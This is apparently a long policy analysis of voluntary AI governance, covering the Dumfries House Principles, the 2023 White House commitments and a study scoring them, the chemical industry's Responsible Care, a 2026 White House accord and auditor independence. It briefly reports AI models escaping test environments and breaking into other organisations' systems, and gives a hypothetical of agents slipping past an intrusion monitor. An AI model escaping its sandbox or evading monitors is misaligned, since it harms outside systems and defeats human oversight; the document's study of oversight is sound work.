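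Ditchley has not announced any reporting, a review date or a body to monitor companies. Its director, James Arroyo, called the Principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story" and promised further support for international efforts. The King hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation". Neither set a deadline, though the companies in the White House accord of the same autumn have some deadlines.

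### What would count as a breach

Three of the five questions have the same answer for all ten principles. Companies have no obligation to follow them, no third party has the power to interpret them, and a company that ignores them risks only bad publicity. The answers on precision and evidence vary more, as the principles on human accountability and fair shares show.

ABC News reports the first of these as a rule that humans must always be in control of AI. The published heading is narrower, because it concerns accountability and applies only "where stakes are ultimate". Someone can be accountable for a system without controlling it. For example, a general who launches an autonomous weapon could be held accountable for every death it causes without having chosen any of its targets. The passage that Faisal describes is closer to control, because it leaves the decision to kill with a human.

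That passage is precise for a document of this kind, but a company could still satisfy it on paper. Suppose a health insurer's software recommends which treatments to refuse, and one doctor signs 960 refusals in an eight-hour day, an average of 30 seconds each. The company could claim that a human made every decision because the doctor signed each one.

A drafter would have to define which decisions are covered before anyone could call this a breach. Refusing to pay for an operation, or moving a patient to the bottom of a waiting list, may or may not count as denying care. The drafter would also have to set conditions for the person who decides, such as access to the patient's file, enough time to read it, and freedom to overrule the software without harm to their career.

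To show that the doctor was making the decisions, the insurer would need to record each recommendation, the doctor's decision and the time between them, and let an auditor see the records. If the doctor almost never overruled the software, that alone would prove little, because the software might usually be right. The auditor could also slip in fictional files with plainly wrong recommendations. If the doctor signed nearly all of those, that would show the doctor was not deciding anything.

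The rule also has to assign the duty to someone. In this example the insurer decides, while the companies that Ditchley names mostly supply the technology. A developer would need a different rule, for instance a duty to write contracts that forbid such refusals without proper review, and to cut off customers who ignore the ban.

The principle of fair shares is much vaguer. Take its least abstract part, the burden of supplying data centres. Suppose a new one forces the local network operator to spend £60 million on cables and substations. The region has a million households, and the data centre will use 40% of the electricity while the households use the rest. There are at least three ways to divide the bill:

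| Idea of fairness | Data centre pays | Average household pays |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever causes a cost should bear it | £60 million | nothing |
| Users should pay in proportion to the electricity they use | £24 million | £36 |
| The region should pay, because it gains jobs and tax revenue | nothing | £60 |

The owner could call any of these fair. Nobody can identify a breach until someone chooses one of them, for example with a rule that owners pay for any grid expansion their data centres require. An energy regulator could check compliance using invoices and meter readings, and refuse to connect an owner who hadn't paid.

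Benefits are harder to handle than burdens. No single company controls how the world shares the gains from AI, so each can blame the others if the result is unfair. To enforce the principle, someone would first have to give each company a specific task, such as offering its models to state schools at cost. Compliance would be easy to check, but some of the people who accepted the principle might well reject that policy.

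### A private room and a royal host

The strongest argument for confidential talks is that they allow candour. An executive who publicly admits that their company released a model too early gives competitors and potential litigants something to use against it. In private, the executive can admit this and ask whether rivals would accept a common limit. LaCasse quotes the King acknowledging "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" and praising the participants' willingness to listen. This is some evidence of frank discussion, though it comes from the host.

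Attendance is easier to verify. Senior people from competing companies came to Scotland, and Arroyo said the gathering would have been impossible without the King. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told reporters that an invitation to Buckingham Palace has a certain cachet. He also said Britain has an independent voice because, unlike the United States and China, it is not leading the world in AI. ABC News points out that the monarch can also bring people together away from party politics.

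But the King has little to bargain with. As a constitutional monarch, he can't threaten companies with a bill in parliament if they reject a commitment, as a minister can. His neutrality made the invitation easy to accept, but it also meant that nobody had to make a major concession.

The larger problem is the lack of a public record of the discussions. If someone had proposed annual public reports and one company had refused, the published text would look the same as if nobody had suggested them. Readers therefore can't tell whether "prudence at the frontier" expresses a shared belief or was the most that the participants could accept. Digital Catapult, by contrast, published an account of what its members discussed at each workshop, including one participant's doubts about standards.

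People affected by AI had, at best, an indirect say in the principles. The Ditchley Foundation mentions leading figures from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy, but names no trade union, patients' group or association of people who live near data centres. Some of the civil society participants may have spoken for such groups. The people affected had a direct interest in the wording, because the text deals with young people's first jobs, poorer pupils, and the land and water that data centres use.

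Ditchley could have told the public more and still kept most of the candour. Its own rule, if it applied, lets participants use what was said as long as they don't identify the speakers. Ditchley could therefore have published the unresolved disagreements without names, then invited comments on a draft before settling the final text. With so few large companies in the room, readers might have guessed who held which view, and some participants might have spoken more carefully as a result. That risk is a good reason to keep the first meeting private, but a much weaker one for withholding every draft until the day of the reception.

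### Quoting the Principles back

Defenders of the Principles do not claim that they can replace law. The Straits Times reports that Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about what people want to live by. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, thought engineers should turn the Principles into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Digital Catapult's working group wanted something similar from its chain of assurances.

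The Principles also have not stopped the British government from seeking firmer rules. Mittelstadt saw a danger that voluntary pledges would stop governments from doing so. Four days before the reception, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI. He wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News.

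The most practical defence, which Thesis9 makes, is that journalists, campaigners and regulators can quote the text back at companies that publicly endorsed it in front of a head of state. If a company later designed a product to manipulate children, they could show that its conduct contradicted its words. Such pressure can work. One practitioner in the study by Kallina and colleagues said that their employer did "a bit" when bad press threatened its numbers.

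The method depends on statements that can be attributed to a specific person or company, so the missing signatures matter. Osborne said that AI developers are responsible for keeping people in control and for making sure that "safety sets the pace of progress", which is a more useful quotation for critics than most of the ten headings. He spoke on the record as an OpenAI executive, so a reporter can quote him to OpenAI the next time it releases a model before finishing its safety tests. For Amazon or Nvidia, the reporter can cite only Ditchley's statement that somebody from the company helped develop the Principles.

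## The 2023 White House commitments, scored against what companies disclosed

Amazon and Nvidia signed nothing at Buckingham Palace, but both had made voluntary commitments in 2023, three years before the White House accord of September 2026. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and stressed their responsibility for AI. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

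The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plainer words, the companies promised to:

1. have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against hackers and disloyal employees;
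4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a recording or an image;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and the loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with great challenges such as cancer and climate change.

These promises vary in precision. The third includes giving access to model weights only to people whose jobs require it, which an auditor could check. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to protecting children, and no one could determine when they had done enough.

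A scope clause in the July text narrowed the promises further. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. A company like Salesforce might never build such a model, so it could have signed that version and promised very little. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

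The Biden administration consulted 20 other countries on the commitments and presented them as a stopgap, calling them a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text included no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty for breaking a commitment, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that a company that broke such a public promise might face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

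### From eight promises to 30 questions

No one in government was scoring companies against the commitments, so four researchers did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. Red-teaming became three indicators: whether a company tests its models internally, whether it also uses outside experts, and whether the tests cover every risk the White House listed. The researchers scored 16 companies on every indicator, producing 480 scores.

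The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers wrote a criterion for each indicator. To score a point for "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or authority.

The researchers counted only documents that a company had deliberately published, such as policies, technical reports and blog posts, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They collected documents by hand, used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more, and read the pages it returned. They ignored anything that appeared after 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship on that date, which for OpenAI was o1.

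Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four researchers then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each. Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial, which is generous because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The scorers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, so the companies could easily have disagreed too about what they had promised.

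An insider threat is an employee who might steal or leak a model's weights. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The researchers scored this promise on a simpler criterion, which was that the company must have such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic scored a point because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published rules for managing the risks of its models, indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Google scored zero because it had published nothing that clearly connected such a programme to its Gemini models, and the researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI. IBM and Nvidia also scored zero because, although they sell related services, neither clearly disclosed using them to protect its own models.

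The scoring leaves out the commitment's requirement that the programme be "robust". Anthropic's point shows that the company wrote about a programme, not that the programme would detect theft. OpenAI's zero doesn't prove that it had no programme.

### Where the companies scored well and badly

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months. The averages for each commitment differ even more:

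| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other labels | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Great challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on the security of weights. One was Palantir, which, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models and so had no such weights to protect. For that reason, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks on this commitment in the detailed tables of the paper's long version, raising the average from 17% to 23%.

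The result for watermarks has a similar problem, because eight of the companies make no models that produce sound or images and each received all four points by default. Those 32 points are about an eighth of all the points in the study. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%, well above the result for any other commitment. Many of them follow a common industry standard for labelling content.

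Companies did best where publishing is easy or helps sell the product. All 16 described what their models can do and had joined a consortium set up by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute direct access to their models, which the researchers required to award the point for sharing information with government. None of the companies ran a lasting programme to help citizens understand AI.

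The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Scores differed more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Its six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. Membership itself counted as evidence for two of the indicators, but that accounts for at most 7 percentage points of the gap.

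### What a zero means

A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without publishing proof, or published proof that the researchers missed. The study therefore measures disclosure rather than conduct. The exception is public reporting, the only commitment in which the companies promised to publish anything, so failing to publish a report on a model within the commitments' scope is itself a breach.

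The researchers knew that companies would fail wherever they disclosed nothing, and accepted this because the companies had made their promises with great publicity and had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule also lets every company raise its score by publishing more.

This argument is weakest for security, where a full description of a company's defences would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues concede this but reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on model weights. The others could presumably disclose as much as that company without putting their models at risk.

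The method can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents some of that abuse from being detected. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on its published report on o1. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, into one week. Wang and colleagues would have had to ignore that report even if it had concerned o1, because it came from the press.

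The two assessments conflict in one case, OpenAI's rewards for finding flaws. Transformer reports that the scheme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, while Wang and colleagues gave the company both points, citing a 2023 OpenAI page as evidence that the scheme covered them. The commitment's vague wording makes such conflicts likely. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a company could arguably comply with a scheme that left out many of the flaws in its models.

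The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Some companies may already have been red-teaming their models. The researchers had no scores from before July 2023 to compare with, and they didn't score companies that had never signed.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Drafters should set precise goals and specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. They should tailor commitments to what each company does, so that a company without models doesn't promise to guard model weights. They should also require companies to show the public what they have done, for instance in a report six months after signing. Anthropic already keeps a web page listing the steps it has taken on each of its commitments, including those it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

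These changes would make the promises more precise and produce better evidence, but the promises would still not be binding. No outside body would have the power to interpret them, and a company whose six-month report showed that it had done nothing would face no penalty.

### Thirty years of practice in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry is the case researchers have studied most closely to learn how much such promises achieve without sanctions. In the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe it as an attempt to fundamentally change corporate culture. By 2000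 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the American programme worked. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone for this.

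Economists had reasons to expect self-regulation to fail. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry tends to suffer when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Companies with poor records could also join to hide among better ones, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Other scholars thought informal pressure could be enough. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where members exchanged methods and a chief executive whose company lagged could be embarrassed in front of the others.

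King and Lenox tested the two views by comparing companies in the programme with companies outside it. In one analysis, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, based on plants whose membership status changed, the programme had no statistically significant effect. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found this evidence inconclusive. Companies had chosen to join, so members may have differed from non-members from the start. If companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to learn from the rest, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Few plants had changed status, which made the other analysis imprecise. The figures for changes in output were also unreliable, since a plant whose output had fallen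 by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

They therefore looked for reasons a company might join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, all its plants join, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey pressure gives it no direct reason to cut pollution. If the Louisiana plant still becomes cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause.

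The data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, plants in the programme did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside it. In several versions of the analysis, their air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7–9% relative to the others. Such pollution was falling by about 6% a year across all the plants, so joining cancelled out roughly a year of progress. The method has weaknesses. Employee numbers are an imperfect measure of output, and the reasoning about Dow fails if lessons from New Jersey make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. The researchers tested for this, and their main result held for different measures of pollution and different periods.

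The findings apply to the programme before it had outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that a defender of the programme responded to criticism by saying the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Neither study shows whether these changes helped.

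Like the early version of Responsible Care, the White House commitments let companies judge their own compliance, with no outside checks and no penalty for a breach. The AI companies also had no association that met thousands of times a year to shame the laggards. But there were only 16 companies, and King and Lenox cite an older theory that small groups cooperate more easily because one or two members may value the industry's reputation enough to bear most of the cost themselves. The companies also had a reason to keep their promises because the government that asked for them could threaten regulation.

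The chemical studies were possible because American law requires plants to report their emissions to a public register, whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members without relying on what the members chose to publish. Wang and colleagues had no such register for AI. Creating one, with mandatory entries on security incidents or safety tests, would do more to show whether companies keep their promises than scoring their websites again.

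### After the change of administration

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order, a binding instruction to federal agencies, that the White House said built on the commitments. This supported the view that principles can prepare the way for law. But a new president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one in 2025.

Wang and colleagues write that the voluntary commitments "were not undone", but there was little to undo because no office had been monitoring them. The White House announcements are now archived under a notice that calls them historical material "frozen in time".

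According to the text, the companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations replaced them, which supports the reading that the commitments did not end with the Biden administration. A signatory could still argue that they did, because it made its promises to that administration, and nobody has the authority to decide between the two readings.

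## The White House accord of September 2026

Three years after the 2023 commitments, AI companies made a shorter set of promises at the White House, this time under pressure because of accidents with their own models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had got outside their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. Several industry leaders were also calling for slower development of the most capable models. On 29 September, President Trump met the heads of the leading developers and signed an accord with six companies.

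Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk's company appears as xAI in the first reports and as SpaceX, the parent of the AI business, in later ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a keynote at a company event that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

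All of these companies except Musk's had made the 2023 commitments. Eleven of the 2023 signatories did not join the accord, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters most, because they develop their own models and also rent out the computing power other companies use to run theirs.

The press uses two names for the document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They are the same text, since both articles describe the same signatories, four commitments and remark about future laws. The second name is probably the document's own heading and the first the White House's label for the agreement.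 "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it on the same day. The accord is therefore about models that companies train and sell now, not a future machine more intelligent than any human.

### Four layers of control

The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. It calls for each company to have "four layers of controls and audits".

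The first layer is internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as it wants, during training and after release, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. For the agent, this could be a program that blocks connections to unknown computers and raises an alarm.

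In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone repairs any faults, perhaps by trying every week to set off the alarm. The accord says companies must "empower" this team, which matters because even a team that does its job well can achieve nothing if managers are free to disregard it. For example, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had ignored staff warnings about security months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face.

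An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Trump sounded unconvinced that outsiders could do this, telling reporters after the meeting, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

The last layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from all the other layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. How independent the committee can be varies by company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of the board.

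The accord specifies who should check a company's work more exactly than the promises of 2023 did, but it is less exact about the work itself. It has no equivalent of the earlier rule on who may have access to model weights, and none of its layers sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord contained no dates. The dates came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials Trump appointed to decide how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and also runs a working group on the accord. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), a period that ends on 12 February 2027.

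On 3 December the force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published the following schedule, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, summarises:

| What each company is to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
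| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, Faisal (2026) reports that the roadmap must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose members scored well on the 2023 commitments. This arrangement will save time, but it could make it harder to see which company is behind.

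The accord's deadlines apply only to starting the work. Each company must hire an auditor by December 31, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Companies must have standards for their controls by the end of January, but have no deadline for putting the controls fully into practice. The controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined.

Reports differ on how firm the deadlines are. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) refers to "firm deadlines" that companies "must" meet, although it also describes the accord as voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which wrote of "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". Faisal reports that the White House said the companies "will aim"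 to carry out all the measures, while Stan lists only the board meeting as an aim. These differences in wording do not change the legal position. Neither the White House nor the companies have announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

The schedule makes part of the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, because "hire an external auditor by 31 December" leaves little to interpret. But only the roadmap has to be public, so a company could form its team, hire its auditor and convene its directors without publicly disclosing any of it.

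### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", but unlike a constitution, it cannot be enforced by courts. The task force has no statutory authority either (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not specify how they would respond to such a failure. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but it is not a crime for a company to fail to hire an auditor.

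The phrase still means something, because people who make a promise ought to keep it even if no court would make them, and others may fairly blame them if they don't. The accord suits this kind of pressure better than the Dumfries House Principles do, because named people signed it on behalf of named companies. For example, if Google has no auditor on 1 January, a journalist can ask Pichai why.

It is less clear to whom the companies owe this duty. The recipient of a promise can normally release the person who made it. If the companies made theirs to Trump, he could release them, and a successor might not care, whereas no one could release them from a promise to the public. The wording suggests that they made it to the public, because the signatories write of a positive future "for the American people and the world" and commit themselves to the four layers whether or not the law requires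 them. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that this promise ended with the administration, although it could argue that about the commitments of 2023.

Outsiders can also blame a company only for failures they know about. They may well find out that it has no auditor, but are unlikely to learn that its auditor is poor. Moral pressure is therefore better at getting companies to meet the deadlines than at improving the quality of their audits, which matters more for safety.

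### Two companies that both comply

In *Fortune*, Schellman CEO Desai (2026) criticises the accord for requiring independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord also doesn't specify which tests an auditor must run or what anyone must publish. Desai concludes that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with reviews of very different rigour.

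Alder and Birch both sell software agents, and both have a monitor that should raise an alarm when an agent tries to enter someone else's computer system. Alder hires a consultancy that helped design its monitor and hopes for more such work. The contract allows ten days and covers only the agents that customers use, not the newer ones that Alder runs internally. The consultants read the manual, interview four engineers and pick 40 alarms from the log. Staff responded to all 40 within an hour, as the manual requires, so the consultants report that the control is operating as intended.

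Birch hires evaluators who have no other business with it. It gives them three months and access to models still in training. They have agents try to get past the monitor in 200 different ways, and 26 of the attempts succeed without setting off an alarm. Birch closes 21 of these gaps before the evaluators publish a summary. In it, they disclose that five gaps remain open but don't explain how to exploit them.

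Alder's consultants could not have found such gaps, because an alarm log does not record intrusions that set off no alarm. Yet both companies have an external auditor and a report for the board. Alder can truthfully announce that its auditor found no faults, while Birch has to explain why 13% of the attacks got through. A customer who sees only these two findings will probably buy from Alder. As long as the scope of a review stays private, the more careful company pays for its review and then loses reputation because of it.

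The accord could reasonably be read as requiring an auditor to assess all of a company's controls, including those on internal models, in which case Alder has broken it. But nobody has the authority to impose that reading. Even under it, the auditor only assesses whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If Alder never meant to monitor its internal agents, the lack of a monitor is not a fault. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, similarly objects that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

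Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as *Fortune* states above her article. Her proposals include minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would favour firms like hers over a small group of researchers who may be better at breaking models, so the proposals should be treated with some caution. Readers can check the gap she identifies for themselves by looking for a definition of "independent" in the one-page text.

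### What makes an auditor independent

Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 AI experts and safety evaluators published a letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter's signatories argued that outside oversight would be credible only if evaluators had genuine independence, deep access to the systems, and protection from retaliation for unfavourable findings, according to IBTimes' *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter* (2026).

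The first two conditions are in tension. An evaluator who spends a year inside a company sees far more than one who visits for ten days, but also eats lunch with the people under review and depends on the company for a pass, a computer and the next contract. Financial auditing has long had this problem. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required that a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, hire a listed company's auditor. The accord's board committee receives the auditor's reports, and the companies could let it hire the auditor as well.

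Copying the rules for accountants would not be enough, because the supply of qualified people is so different. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers think, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background is enough for the whole job. Many of the people who can test a frontier model have probably worked for a developer or sold services to one. A ban on all past ties might therefore leave the companies with independent auditors who lack the skill to find problems. A ban only on reviewing one's own work would exclude Alder's consultants and few others.

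A useful way to judge independence is to ask what would happen to the auditor after a bad report. The main dangers are fairly easy to foresee, and each has a possible remedy:

| Danger | A rule that would reduce it |
|---|---|
| The auditor helped to build the controls | No firm may review anything it worked on in the past three years |
| The company narrows the review | All companies agree on a minimum scope, and each report lists what the auditor did not examine |
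| The company buries the result | The auditor may publish a summary once the company has had 90 days to make repairs |
| The company drops a critical auditor | Contracts run for several years, and only the board committee can end one early, giving public reasons |

None of these rules would require a company to reveal how its defences work. They would have made the review much less attractive to Alder, because the report would have had to list the internal agents as unexamined.

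The accord lets each company select its own auditor, so even an auditor with a spotless record knows that the company could choose a more lenient one. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for external checks in September while building private oversight systems, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asked who would pick the watchdogs. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by the legal journal *Just Security*, similarly questioned whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight.

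An industry body could take over the choice, or at least approve the candidates. Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on such a body, following a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Clayton may allow the industry to set up such an organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

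The comparison with brokers leaves out the legal basis of that authority's power. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it, so a broker it expels loses the right to do business. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary organization could keep selling its models. Without a similar law, the body could write good rules for auditors but would struggle to apply them to a company that didn't want them.

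### A first step or a substitute for law

The signatories and their supporters have a reasonable case. The accord took shape within weeks, while Congress was at an impasse, and the companies can revise its standards whenever their models improve. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a reason for this flexibility when he said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. A statute based on that report might have become obsolete too.

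In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI open. The accord also leaves room for binding rules, since the signatories write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If all six companies already have auditors and board committees when that happens, legislators could make existing practice a legal duty, and the companies could hardly claim that they were unable to comply.

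Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, rejects this approach. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, which imposes its costs on the public. A developer that is liable for the damage when its agent breaks into a hospital's computers has a financial reason to find the flaw beforehand, and to prefer Birch's kind of audit to Alder's. The accord creates no such reason, because the company pays for a thorough audit, while much of the damage from a poor one falls on outsiders.

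AI companies can still be held liable under ordinary law. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But Anthropic also cited uncertainty about which laws apply, and the accord does nothing to reduce it. When no one can estimate the legal risk, companies have little basis for deciding how much to spend on an audit.

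The two sides agreed on the four layers but disagreed about what should follow. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done. There is some evidence for each view. The task force agreed in October to commission a report on AI risks that will include "model control and accountability", and in December it obtained the deadlines. But it did not discuss new laws or rules at its October meeting, and Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord. This fits Mittelstadt's warning about voluntary pledges.

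Some people outside the administration want to make parts of the accord compulsory. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, argues that the government should require embedded independent reviewers right away, while a commission works out the rest. The November elections may have improved the prospects for such a rule. Members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He expects this to favour a light law over a strict one. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in both chambers.

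## The European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI

Under a European scheme that predates the White House accord, the organisation that builds or uses an AI system answers a list of questions about it and keeps the answers. The scheme needs no auditor, whereas the accord lets each company choose its own. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in June 2018, wrote the list. Digital Catapult's working group took its seven principles from the same experts.

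### Fifty-two experts and nine months

The Commission chose 52 people from 28 countries to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count lobbying associations as well as companies as industry, which brings the industry total to 26, half the group.

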